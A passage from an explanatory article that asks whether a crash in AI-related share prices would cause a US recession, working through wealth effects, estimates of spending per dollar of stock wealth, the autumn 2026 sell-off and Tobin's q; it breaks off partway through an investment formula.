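# Would a collapse in AI share prices cause a recession? How stock losses reduce demand, and what past technology crashes did to spending

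## What the question means: share prices, total spending and recessions

AI-related shares are those of companies whose value depends largely on artificial intelligence: chipmakers such as Nvidia, the cloud-computing companies that build data centers, and developers such as Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026. If the prices of these shares collapsed, shareholders would be poorer on paper. A recession would follow only if enough households and companies then spent less, for long enough, and other spending did not make up the difference.

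This question is about falling share prices. Job losses caused by AI that works well are a separate issue with a different mechanism. The answer does not depend on whether AI shares are a bubble, meaning priced well above what the companies' future profits can justify. Soundly valued shares can also fall a long way, for instance when interest rates rise, and the same fall would make their owners just as much poorer.

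### Total spending and paper losses

Aggregate demand is total spending on what an economy produces. National accountants break it into five parts:

C + I + G + X − M

C is consumption, or household spending. I is investment, which here means business spending on equipment, software and buildings, plus new housing and changes in inventories. Buying shares does not count as investment. G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because the other terms include spending on goods made abroad. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to a manufacturer in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $70 million, and spending on American output rises by $30 million.

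The sum equals gross domestic product (GDP) by definition, since unsold goods count as purchases by the firm that made them. The identity therefore can't show what causes GDP to change, but it helps to check claims about "lost spending", because a fall in spending doesn't always reduce GDP. If households buy fewer imported phones, consumption (C) and imports (M) fall by the same amount and GDP doesn't change.

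Share prices are not part of the GDP formula. Suppose a retiree owns 100 shares that fall from $200 to $120. She has lost $8,000, but factories and shops have not made or sold any less. If she sells the shares, the buyer pays her $12,000 for an existing asset, and only the broker's fee counts towards GDP. Her loss starts to reduce GDP when she cuts her spending, for example by putting off a new kitchen.

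Share prices can also rise without a matching rise in production. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026), a quarterly summary from the US central bank, distinguishes changes in household wealth due to buying and saving from those due to changes in the price of what people already own. Between April and June 2026, the value of households' shares rose by $10.7 trillion, mostly because of higher prices. That gain equals nearly half of what American consumers spend in a year, but almost none of it counted as production.

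### When a downturn counts as a recession

In the United States, the accepted judge of when a recession has occurred is a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee considers depth, breadth and duration, and an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. The slump of early 2020 lasted only two months from peak to trough, but the committee counted it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

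The committee works mainly from monthly figures, which it weighs without a fixed formula: employment, personal income excluding government transfers, consumer spending, sales by manufacturers and traders, and industrial production. According to its guidance, falls in consumer spending usually account for only a small part of the fall in GDP during a recession, with 2020 as the exception. On that record, business investment deserves at least as much attention as consumer spending after a stock market crash, although most public discussion concerns shoppers.

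Newspapers often use a simpler test, two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. *Today in wonky economic ephemera* (2020) traces its popularity to 1974, when the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics roughly translated the NBER's definition into numbers. The full list of criteria also included a 1.5 percent fall in output, a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment to at least 6 percent, and falling employment in more than three quarters of industries. These other criteria have mostly dropped out of use.

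The NBER committee does not define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, because two tiny declines in a row would qualify without any significant downturn. The rule also uses only GDP, while the committee gives equal weight to gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up what people and firms earn from it. And the rule cannot identify the months in which a recession starts and ends. The definition matters here because the rule would exclude the closest precedent for an AI crash. The recession of March to November 2001, which followed the crash in internet shares, did not contain two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

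The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* notes that output can keep growing but so slowly that unemployment rises, which some people call a "growth recession". An AI crash that cut growth from 3 percent to 1 percent might put many people out of work without counting as a recession.

Since 1980 the committee has officially announced each peak in the economy four to twelve months after it occurred. It announced the 2001 recession on November 26 of that year, in what turned out to be the recession's last month. If the American economy peaked in November 2026, the committee would probably announce it between spring and late autumn of 2027.

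### From share prices to jobs

When share prices fall, households that own shares feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Companies also invest less, because raising money by selling shares becomes more expensive and because a lower valuation often reflects lower expectations for their planned projects. Jeffrey Korzenik, chief economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, said in Marketplace's *How a falling stock market could dent consumer spending* (2026) that the loss of confidence could spread to manufacturers with no link to AI, though he thought only a serious decline would have a big impact. Firms that sell less then cut output and staff, and the people they lay off spend less in turn. Debt makes the loss larger, since borrowers whose assets have lost value may have to sell them or may be unable to borrow. The Federal Reserve can counter the fall in spending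 by cutting interest rates, and the government can do so by spending more or taxing less.

Each link can be weak. For example, a crash could destroy trillions of dollars of wealth and barely reduce consumption if the shareholders hardly adjust their spending.

### Who owns the shares

Household net worth is what households own, including shares and homes, minus what they owe. In the United States, it was $195.9 trillion at the end of June 2026, including a small part that belongs to nonprofit organizations. That was 8.28 times annual disposable income, the highest ratio on record according to the Federal Reserve. Shares made up $74.0 trillion of the total, including those people hold through mutual funds, life insurance and retirement accounts such as 401(k) plans.

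Dividing one by the other gives 37.8 percent. The same division for the first quarter of 2000, at the height of the internet boom, gives 30.8 percent, using two of the central bank's long-run series, *Directly and Indirectly Held Corporate Equities; Asset, Level* (2026) and *Net Worth, Level* (2026).

Other published figures are lower, mostly because they measure different things. *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, gives 31 percent now and 26 percent in 2000. He counts shares that households hold directly and through mutual funds, but not workplace retirement plans. He estimates the most recent quarters from the level of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports 33 percent for the end of 2025 and about 27 percent for 2000, but as a share of everything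 households own, before subtracting debts. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, written in late 2025, puts stocks at 21 percent of household wealth, about a quarter more than at the dot-com peak, but does not define the measure. A number that low would fit a count of directly held shares alone.

| What the measure counts | Early 2000 | Most recent |
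|---|---|---|
| All shares, including those in funds and retirement accounts, as a share of net worth (Federal Reserve data) | 30.8% | 37.8% (June 2026) |
| The same shares as a share of total assets (Federal Reserve and Axios) | about 27% | 34.0% (June 2026) |
| Directly held shares plus mutual funds, as a share of net worth (Econbrowser) | 26% | 31% (autumn 2026, estimated) |
| "Stocks" as a share of household wealth, undefined (The Economist) | about 17% (implied) | 21% (late 2025) |

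American households' exposure to shares is between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter higher than in 2000 on every measure, though the level of exposure varies widely between measures. The broadest measure is probably the right one for studying spending, because someone whose 401(k) halves has lost money whether or not the shares are in their own name.

Most American adults own some stock, but the richest tenth of households own most of it. In an April 2026 Gallup survey cited by the Motley Fool, 58 percent of adults said they owned shares, directly or through a fund or retirement account. The Federal Reserve estimates that the bottom half of households by wealth held 1.1 percent of directly held shares and mutual funds in early 2026. The next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, down from 16.8 percent in early 2000, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual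 Fund Shares* (2026). That leaves about 87 percent for the richest tenth. The richest 1 percent alone held $28.3 trillion, about half of the household total, in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

These shares are estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes how staff project them to the current quarter from a detailed household survey that runs only every three years. The figures also leave out workplace retirement plans, which are less concentrated at the top, so they somewhat overstate how concentrated the exposure is. Even so, the losses from an AI crash would fall mainly on people with plenty of other resources. They are less likely to have to cut back, but they also do a large part of the country's spending.

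When a traditional pension promises a fixed income, the employer or state government behind it takes the gain or loss on its investments, rather than the household. The Federal Reserve lists these pensions separately from households' shares, at $16.7 trillion, and that figure did not change in the spring of 2026 while households' shares rose from $63.3 trillion to $74.0 trillion. A crash would still reduce spending through these pensions, but slowly, as employers and taxpayers paid in more to make up the shortfall.

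Foreigners had about $18 trillion of exposure to American stocks in late 2025, according to The Economist. If losses on these stocks led them to spend less, most of the drop in spending would be in their own countries, and it would affect the United States by reducing American exports.

How much of this counts as AI depends on the definition. Nvidia clearly counts, but Alphabet and Amazon are harder to classify because their advertising and retail businesses would still be worth a great deal if AI disappointed, and there is no agreed way to split their value. The Economist attributed nearly half of the increase in Americans' wealth over the previous year to AI-related assets. That is a share of the gain, not of total wealth, but the recent gain is the part most obviously at risk.

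### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Chip shares peaked on June 22, 2026, and the S&P 500 set a record on October 6. On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025, and by the next evening it was about 6 percent below its record while American chip shares were 36 percent below theirs, according to Kadoa's *The AI sell-off compared to well-known stock market crashes* (2026). Econbrowser estimated that week's loss of wealth at about $3 trillion.

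The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the sell-off worse. On November 20 the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row, and Nvidia fell 14 percent (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026). From October 6 to that day the S&P 500 lost nearly 12 percent and the far more technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 18 percent. Over the same weeks Nvidia lost 47.5 percent, and Meta and Alphabet lost about a quarter each (Carbonaro, *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*, 2026).

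Huang was only part of the reason for the drop. Veiga (2026), in *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, lists doubts about whether AI will earn enough to pay for its data centers, the industry's growing reliance on borrowed money, an expected rise in interest rates, and a new Congress hostile to data center construction. Investors disagreed about what the drop meant. David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs said that "the bubble is popping and it has much further to go", while Karan Ramchandani of Post Oak Group saw a reassessment in which investors would become choosier about AI companies.

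Then prices partly recovered. Nvidia rose 31.5 percent on the day Huang returned to the job, less than two weeks after leaving it. The S&P 500 ended November at 7,344.73, down only about 2.6 percent for the month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). But on December 4, after a weak jobs report, the index fell again, by 1.4 percent to about 7,300, and the Nasdaq fell 2.3 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

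Monetary policy was not yet providing support. Two days earlier, traders had thought it almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates at its December 8–9 meeting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

Nvidia's shares crashed, but the market as a whole had a "correction", Wall Street's word for a fall of at least 10 percent, and not yet the collapse that could plausibly cause a recession. Veiga cites figures from the research firm CFRA showing that, since 1946, 25 corrections have stopped short of a 20 percent fall, with an average loss of about 14 percent, and 14 have gone further, with an average loss of 32 percent. The S&P 500 lost 49 percent and the Nasdaq 78 percent in the dot-com crash, and the S&P 500 lost 57 percent in the crisis of 2008. If households' shares moved in line with the S&P 500, the fall to November 20 cost them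 roughly $9 trillion, less than they had gained between April and June.

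## How falling share prices reduce household spending

How much less households spend after a crash depends on their marginal propensity to consume (MPC) out of wealth, which is the change in their yearly spending for each dollar of change in what they own. American consumers spend about $22.5 trillion a year. Suppose the fall in share prices through November 20, 2026 cost them $9 trillion and they expected the loss to last. An MPC of 3 cents would then reduce their spending by $270 billion a year, or 1.2 percent. An MPC of 1 cent would reduce it by $90 billion, or 0.4 percent. Economists were arguing over these two MPC figures in November 2026.

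### Spreading wealth over a lifetime

The usual starting point is the life-cycle model, which the economists Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg developed in the 1950s. In this model, people want a steady standard of living, so they save while they work and spread what they own over the years they have left. They spread losses the same way, so someone who loses $10,000 spends a few hundred dollars less every year for the rest of her life, rather than $10,000 less that year.

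The model gives an exact figure. Suppose a household has wealth W, expects to live T more years and earns a yearly return r after inflation. It wants to take the same amount c out of its wealth at the end of each year until nothing is left. It can afford to do so if the payments, each discounted back to today, add up to W:

W = c/(1+r) + c/(1+r)² + … + c/(1+r)^T

The right-hand side is a geometric series, and its sum is c × (1 − (1+r)^−T) / r. Rearranging gives yearly spending per dollar of wealth:

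c/W = r / (1 − (1+r)^−T)

If a household earns a 3 percent return and spreads a stock market loss evenly over its remaining 30 years, it would spend about 5 cents less each year for every dollar lost, because 0.03 / (1 − 1.03^−30) = 0.051. A $100,000 loss would therefore reduce its spending by about $5,100 a year. About $3,300 of that is the loss itself divided by 30, and the rest is the return that the lost money would have earned.

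The figure is higher for people with fewer years left. With 15 years left it is 8.4 cents, so a retiree who has lost $8,000 on her shares would cut her spending by about $670 a year. With 50 years left it is 3.9 cents. A household that wants to leave its wealth intact to its children has, in effect, an endless horizon, so it spends only the return, which is 3 cents. The figure may be even lower for very rich people. If they already buy everything they want, a crash reduces what they leave to heirs or charities and hardly changes their own spending.

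These figures are small compared with the response to lost wages. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, by the Federal Reserve economists Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), fits a statistical model of American consumption to data from 1964 to 2011. In that model, a dollar of yearly income other than government benefits is associated with 65 cents of spending, and a dollar of wealth with 3.5 cents. A crash that puts people out of work therefore reduces spending far more per dollar lost than one that only shrinks their portfolios.

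### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula treats the loss as permanent, but households may not. If investors become nervous and demand a higher return for holding shares, while companies' future profits stay the same, share prices fall but every dollar still invested earns more. If the return rises from 3 to 5 percent, a household spreading its wealth over 30 years can spend 6.5 cents a year per dollar instead of 5.1, so its wealth could fall 22 percent without reducing its sustainable spending. If share prices fall because AI profits will never arrive, households don't get a higher return to offset the loss.

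Some studies using national data estimate that households change their spending by up to about 6 cents for each dollar change in stock wealth, according to the literature review in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021). Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson argued in 2004 that most changes in American household wealth are temporary, and that spending follows only the lasting ones. On their view, shareholders who never expected the gains of 2026 to last had little reason to spend more, so they have little reason to cut back now that some of those gains have gone.

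Spending also reacts slowly. Many people don't look at their retirement accounts for months, and a family that has booked a holiday usually goes on it. Visa's *Weighing the wealth effect*, a study from the long expansion of the 2010s, finds that the response is largest one year after wealth changes. Spending eventually changes by 4.5 cents for each dollar change in total wealth. The effect is especially large for travel and home improvement and small for groceries and drugstores. It is also larger when prices fall than when they rise. If that difference is real, studies of booms will understate how much a crash reduces spending.

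Retirement accounts probably weaken the effect of falling share prices on spending. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that these accounts hold roughly a third of American households' stock wealth, and US law generally adds a 10 percent tax to withdrawals before age 59½. A 45-year-old whose 401(k) has lost a third of its value may save more out of each paycheck, which would reduce her spending immediately, but she could also put this off for as long as twenty years.

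Two other effects might make households cut spending by more than the life-cycle formula implies. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a note for the French central bank, Bigot and Espic (2026) point out that rising share prices make it easier for households to borrow and reduce their need to save for emergencies. A crash would reverse both effects, making it harder to borrow and increasing the need to save.

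### Why a simple correlation misleads

Share prices and consumer spending often fall together, but this is weak evidence for the wealth effect, in which households spend less because their shares have lost value. Share prices depend on expected profits, so investors who expect a recession sell at once. Households cut back some months later, when employers reduce hours and lay people off. Spending would therefore fall after share prices even if no shareholder reacted to a paper loss. Economists call this the leading indicator effect, and a study that ignores it will overstate the wealth effect.

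Studies of national totals can also understate the wealth effect. Suppose the central bank cuts interest rates whenever shares fall, and other people buy cars because loans are cheaper. If the cut is the right size, their extra spending offsets the fall in shareholders' spending, and total consumption doesn't change. A study of national totals would then find no wealth effect, even though shareholders had cut back sharply.

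Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by comparing people or places within one economy. Poor data limited the early attempts. In 2001, Dynan and Maki used an American spending survey to compare households with and without shares, and found an MPC of 5 to 15 cents. Dynan found a weaker effect after extending the sample to 2008. The survey didn't measure investment gains directly, and 30 percent of households with securities reported no change in their holdings during the strong market of 1995 to 1998. Two other teams compared American states, and both found almost no effect from shares.

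### Counties with more and fewer shareholders

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared US counties with different levels of share ownership. When the national market moves, a county whose residents own a lot of shares relative to their wages gains or loses more than one whose residents own few. Interest rates and recession fears affect both, so if employment in the two counties then diverges, and nothing else about wealthy places explains it, the gains or losses on shares are the likely cause.

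No agency publishes share ownership by county, so the three economists estimated it from tax returns for 1989 to 2015. They used the ratio of share prices to dividends to convert residents' reported dividends into the value of their shares. They then adjusted for older investors' preference for high-dividend companies and added an estimate for retirement accounts. To calculate each county's gain or loss in each quarter, they multiplied the value of its residents' shares by the market's return. They compared these gains and losses with payroll records that cover about 95 percent of American jobs.

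The effects took almost two years to build up. If residents of a county with 200,000 jobs and $10 billion a year in wages gained $100 million on their shares, then by the study's estimates the county would have about 15 more jobs and a yearly payroll $2.2 million higher seven quarters later. Much of the increase came in shops, restaurants and hotels, whose customers are mostly local, and home building also responded strongly. Employment did not rise in farming, mining and manufacturing, which sell most of their output elsewhere. This is what one would expect if local shareholders were spending more, whereas a general boom in wealthy counties would probably have helped their factories too.

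The study infers the change in spending from the change in local payrolls, which it treats as the product of three things: the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the local multiplier (how much total local income rises for each dollar of new spending) and labor's share of income. With standard values for the last two, the MPC is 3.2 cents a year for each dollar of stock wealth, two years after the change in wealth. Nationally, the study estimates that a 20 percent rise in share values would raise total wages by at least 1.7 percent and hours worked by at least 0.7 percent after two years, if the central bank did nothing to counter it. The same estimates imply that a 20 percent fall would reduce wages and hours by as much.

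The study's weak point is its assumption that wealthy counties respond like other counties to everything else that moves with the stock market. The study compared counties only within the same state and quarter, and allowed for wealthier counties reacting differently to bond prices, house prices and national income. Wealthy counties were not growing unusually fast before the market rose, and state data on consumer spending gave a similar result. These checks make the causal interpretation fairly convincing for the period studied, but that period ended more than a decade ago.

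### Swedish tax records

Sweden taxed wealth until 2007, so its tax authority received a year-end list of every share, bond and fund that each household held outside retirement accounts. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) uses these records for 1999 to 2007. It calculates each household's spending as the income left after saving, debt payments and property deals, and checks the results against surveys.

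Even perfect records can't show on their own whether share gains cause spending, because people choose their shares and sell them when they need money. A family that sells shares to buy a car has a smaller gain and higher spending in the same year, but the gain didn't cause the spending. Di Maggio and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating what each household would have gained if it had kept its portfolio from earlier years. They also left out shares in the household's own industry. When telephone shares fall, a telephone engineer who owns some might spend less because she fears for her job, and including those shares would make her losses look like the cause.

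Households in the top 30 percent by financial wealth spent about 3 cents more for each extra dollar of gains they had not cashed in. The response was much the same in the top 5 percent as between the 70th and 90th percentiles, but households in the bottom half spent 23 cents more. Financial wealth relative to income explained the difference better than wealth alone. Households whose financial wealth came to less than six months of income spent almost 40 cents of each extra dollar, while nearly everyone else spent about 3 cents. People with small savings relative to their income keep them for emergencies, so when those savings shrink, they cut spending to rebuild them. But the bottom half owned less than 7 percent of the shares, so even at 23 cents per dollar, their spending adds at most 1.6 cents to the average response.

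The same households spent between 40 and 60 cents of each extra dollar of dividends. A rational investor would treat a dollar of dividends and a dollar of gains alike, since either can pay for a holiday. The researchers think people manage them as two separate sources of income. If Americans do the same, a fall in share prices would reduce spending far less if companies maintained their dividends than if it forced them to cut dividends.

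Sweden around 2000 had a more generous welfare state than the United States has in 2026, and the study does not cover money in retirement accounts. Still, two unrelated methods in two countries gave about 3 cents for the people who own most of the shares, which is the main reason economists so often use that figure.

### Has the effect become weaker or stronger?

Beach and colleagues' model, which predicts consumption from income, government benefits and household wealth, fitted the American data well until about 2012. But between 2012 and 2019, consumers spent about 4.5 percent less than it predicted. The model fits the later data if the MPC is allowed to fall over time. The estimated MPC was about 3.3 to 3.4 cents for each dollar of wealth in the 1990s and early 2000s, and just under 2.7 cents from around 2016.

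The authors attribute the decline to the rising share of wealth held by high-income households. They estimated an MPC of 0.8 cents per extra dollar of wealth for the fifth of households with the highest incomes and 7.5 cents for everyone else. The average therefore depends on how much of the wealth each group owns. It is 3.3 cents if the top fifth holds 62 percent and 2.7 cents if it holds 72 percent. The top fifth's actual share rose by about 10 percentage points between 1989 and 2024, which accounts for nearly all of the estimated decline. *Wealth Heterogeneity and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Wealth* (Garbinti, Lamarche and Savignac, 2025) also found lower MPCs among wealthier households in several European countries.

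These figures cover all wealth, including homes. When Beach and colleagues separated out shares, the MPC was slightly above 1 cent. Readers of the study often miss this distinction. Econbrowser, for example, took 2.6 cents from the study as the value for 2019, applied it to the $3 trillion that shareholders lost in early November 2026, and got an $80 billion cut in consumption. The study's figure for shares would give a cut of a little over $30 billion. The consultancy RSM did use the figures for shares in *Surging equities and the trickle up economy* (2026), and estimated about $8 billion of spending for every $1 trillion of gains, or less than 1 cent per dollar.

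Like all work with national totals, this method can't separate the wealth effect from the leading indicator effect, and it doesn't capture spending cuts that the Federal Reserve offsets. That may be why its figure for shares is only a third of the county study's.

Bigot and Espic reached a more worrying conclusion with a similar model. They model quarterly growth in American consumption using income, benefits, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500, and assume that consumption tends to return to a long-run relationship with income and wealth. They found that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent growth in consumption in 2025, close to its contribution just before the 2008 crisis. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) attributes to them an MPC of about 2.7 cents per dollar of stock wealth, but their note reports contributions to growth and gives no figure in cents.

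The two claims could both be true. Half of 2025's growth was roughly $210 billion of extra spending. At 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, that would require wealth to rise by about $8 trillion. But Bigot and Espic applied a model estimated on data from 1990 to 2019 to 2025. If households became less responsive to wealth after the pandemic, the model would not reflect the change and would overstate how much of the growth came from wealth.

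Private-sector forecasters have published higher figures. In late 2025, Bernard Yaros of the consultancy Oxford Economics put the MPC out of stock wealth at 5 cents per dollar, up from less than 2 cents in 2010 (Ma 2025, *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*). He expected it to rise further because more retirees are living off their wealth and digital media spread market news faster. He estimated that a year of gains in technology shares would add nearly $250 billion to annual consumption. Ma also describes the effect as a 0.05 percent rise in spending for every 1 percent rise in stock wealth, but that would amount to less than 2 cents per dollar, because households' shares are worth about three times what they spend in a year.

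Seven months earlier, Oxford Economics' *US wealth effects are packing a larger punch than ever* (2025) had put the response at 14 cents per dollar of financial wealth, a category that also includes bonds and bank deposits. The broader category doesn't obviously justify a figure almost three times the firm's later estimate, so neither number deserves much weight without details of how the firm calculated it. According to Ma, analysts at the bank JPMorgan estimated that households had gained more than $5 trillion in a year from 30 AI-linked stocks and were spending about $180 billion a year more as a result. That implies roughly 3.5 cents per dollar, which is closer to the academic studies.

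| Source | Kind of wealth | Evidence | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | Shares | US counties, 1989–2015 | 3.2 |
| Di Maggio and colleagues | Shares outside retirement accounts | Swedish households, 1999–2007 | About 3 for the wealthiest 30%; 23 for the bottom half |
| Beach and colleagues | All household wealth | US national data | 3.3 before 2012, 2.7 after |
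| Beach and colleagues | Shares | US national data | Slightly above 1 |
| RSM | Shares | Beach and colleagues' figures, applied to 2026 | Under 1 |
| Yaros, in Ma | Shares | Oxford Economics estimate, 2025 | 5 |
| JPMorgan, in Ma | 30 AI-linked stocks | Analysts' estimate, 2025 | About 3.5 (implied) |

A crash could reduce spending by more now than in 2000 even if the MPC is lower, because Americans own far more stock relative to what they spend. Household stock wealth was roughly twice a year's consumption at the peak in 2000 and is about 3.3 times today. At an MPC of 3 cents, a 10 percent fall in share prices would have cut consumption by about 0.6 percent then and would cut it by 1 percent now. The MPC would have to drop below 2 cents for the same percentage fall to cut consumption by less than it would have in 2000. This may help explain why *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*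 (Mitra and Rapach, Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 2026) found that the response of consumption to stock wealth has strengthened over time, while Beach and colleagues found a falling MPC.

### Dependence on wealthy shoppers

Mark Zandi, chief economist at the analysis firm Moody's, thinks the economy has become fragile because so much spending now comes from people who own shares. According to *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026), the highest-income fifth of households, who make about $200,000 a year or more, account for 60 percent of consumer spending, up from 50 percent in the run-up to the internet bubble. They also hold almost 90 percent of shares and mutual funds. In the year to early 2026, their spending grew by 4 percent after inflation, while everyone else's did not grow.

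Zandi said in EconoFact's *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (2026) that rising wealth, especially from AI shares, is driving much of the spending by high-income households. The timing is consistent with this, but these households may also be spending more because their pay has gone up, and figures for income groups don't separate the two causes. The New York Fed (2025) also found that real spending since 2023 had grown among high-income households, stayed flat among middle-income households and fallen among low-income households. But it found that spending had grown faster among young households than old ones. Older people own more shares, so their spending should have grown faster if the stock market were the main cause.

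The JPMorganChase Institute's *More U.S. households are supporting spending by drawing on investment wealth* (September 2026) used bank records to track the money that people move from investment accounts into checking accounts. The share of people who took out more than they put in had doubled since 2019. Their net withdrawals grew from the equivalent of 3.5 percent of total spending in April 2019 to 6.8 percent in April 2026. Higher-income people over 65 led the rise, but it occurred in every age and income group.

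The withdrawal records don't measure the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), because people can withdraw money without spending more. A new retiree who sells shares to replace her salary may spend exactly what she did before, and some of the money may go on taxes or a deposit for a child's house. But the records do show which people a crash would affect soon, because anyone who lives partly on sales of shares would have to sell more of them at lower prices or spend less.

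Wealthy households would bear most of the losses from a fall in share prices, but they cut their spending by little for each dollar they lose. If share values fell by $9 trillion, the top fifth of households would lose about $8 trillion. At 3 cents per dollar lost, they would spend about $240 billion a year less, a cut of 1.8 percent, which is less than half of the previous year's growth in their spending. At Beach and colleagues' estimate of 0.8 cents, the cut would be about $65 billion, or 0.5 percent. The other four-fifths of households would then cut their spending by about the same dollar amount, because they own only a tenth of the shares but cut back much more for each dollar they lose.

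### One cent or three

On November 17, 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman argued that the wealth effect has been much smaller since the pandemic, with household spending changing by about 1 cent for each dollar change in wealth. Dean Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, replied the same day in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026), using the conventional estimate of 3 cents.

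Furman's case, as Baker describes it, is based on consumption's share of GDP. Stock wealth has grown enormously in the past five years. If people spent 3 cents a year of every new dollar of stock wealth, consumption should have grown faster than the rest of the economy, but its share of GDP isn't especially high. That share was 67.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026).

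A rough calculation shows how much spending is missing. Households' shares were worth about 2.2 times annual GDP in June 2026. If the ratio was 1.5 before the pandemic, the increase should have raised consumption's share of GDP by about 2 percentage points at an MPC of 3 cents per dollar, or by 0.7 points at 1 cent. Other changes in the economy could easily hide a rise of 0.7 points, but less easily one of 2 points. Beach and colleagues' model also supports Furman, because with the old MPC it predicts far more consumption after 2020 than occurred.

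Timing may explain part of the gap. If spending takes one to two years to respond to share prices, hardly any of the effect of the large gain in spring 2026 could have shown up by the third quarter. But the S&P 500 had already risen by around 80 percent between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, and most of the spending resulting from that rise should have appeared by now.

The JPMorganChase Institute describes consumer spending as still high relative to household income, which would fit a larger wealth effect than spending's share of GDP suggests. The two measures can differ if less of GDP is reaching households as income they can spend, for example because companies keep more of their profits. Weak income growth would then have held spending down while stock wealth pushed it up, and spending's share of GDP would reflect only the net result.

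A more serious objection is that Furman's test uses national totals, which can hide a wealth effect if policy offsets it. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023 to slow spending. Wealthy people may have spent 3 cents of each new dollar while higher rates stopped others from buying cars and furniture. The county study avoids this problem because interest rates are the same in every county, but its data end in 2015, so it can't rule out that the effect has changed since. Furman's 1 cent is therefore a plausible estimate of how much national consumption has moved with share prices after everything else adjusted. It is weaker evidence of how much shareholders would cut back if they lost their gains and nobody else was ready to spend more.

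Baker offers a different explanation for the missing consumption, which is that people may be spending their gains on housing. A family that stretches its budget to buy an expensive house probably thinks of the monthly cost as spending. The national accounts count the purchase as investment, and they don't count mortgage payments, property taxes or insurance directly as consumption. Instead, they count what the owner would pay to rent the same house. The difference hardly matters as long as the cost of owning moves with rents, but since the pandemic the cost of buying a home has risen by about 20 percent more than the cost of renting.

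Estimated rents on owner-occupied homes were $2,652 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Baker adds 20 percent, or $530 billion (1.6 percent of GDP), for spending that people may think of as consumption but the national accounts record as saving. Counting this amount as consumption would raise the consumption share of GDP from 67.6 to about 69.2 percent and close most of the 2-point gap. Baker calls the idea speculative.

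The $530 billion figure is probably far too high. It assumes that every homeowner pays 20 percent more, but a family that bought in 2015 with a fixed-rate mortgage still makes the same monthly payment, and many older owners have no mortgage. Their taxes and insurance have gone up, but these are only part of the cost of a home. If a third of owners were paying the full 20 percent extra, the adjustment would be about $180 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP. It is also unclear how much of the rise in house prices came from stock market gains rather than from cheap mortgages in 2020 and 2021 and a shortage of homes.

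Baker's argument is also less relevant to whether a crash would cause a recession than to how people behave. When a buyer pays an extra $100,000 for an existing house because her shares have done well, the money only changes hands, as it does when someone buys existing shares. If a crash ended such purchases, the lost $100,000 would not itself reduce GDP, though house prices might fall, which Baker expects would reduce spending further. So even if homeowners use their stock market gains as Baker supposes, the first cut in demand for goods and services after a crash could still be closer to 1 cent per dollar lost than to 3.

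## How falling valuations reduce business investment

Business investment swings much more than consumer spending because a company can cancel next year's data center, while households that lose money in the stock market cut their spending gradually over many years. The AI boom has also made business investment unusually large. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that such investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982.

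### Comparing market value with building cost

In 1969 the economist James Tobin proposed that companies decide whether to invest by comparing the price the stock market puts on existing capital with the cost of building more. The ratio is now called Tobin's q:

q = market value of a firm's capital / cost of replacing it

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build and earns $900 million a year after upkeep and the replacement of old servers. If investors want a 6 percent return, they will pay $15 billion for it ($0.9 billion / 0.06), so q, the ratio of its market value to its building cost, is 1.5. A company that builds one gains $5 billion for its shareholders. If investors then decide that such a data center will earn only $480 million a year, its value falls to $8 billion and q falls to 0.8. A company that builds another now loses $2 billion for its shareholders. If it still needs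 the capacity, it can buy a rival's data center for $8 billion, which adds nothing to GDP.

In this example, q would also fall to 0.8 if expected profits stayed the same and investors began to demand a return of 11.25 percent. Companies would have just as much reason to stop building, but households would have less reason to cut spending because their remaining wealth would earn more.

Investment doesn't usually drop to zero as soon as q falls below 1. Changing the pace of building is expensive in itself, so economists normally assume an adjustment cost that rises with the square of the change. The most profitable rate of investment is then:

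I/K = δ + (q − 1)/a

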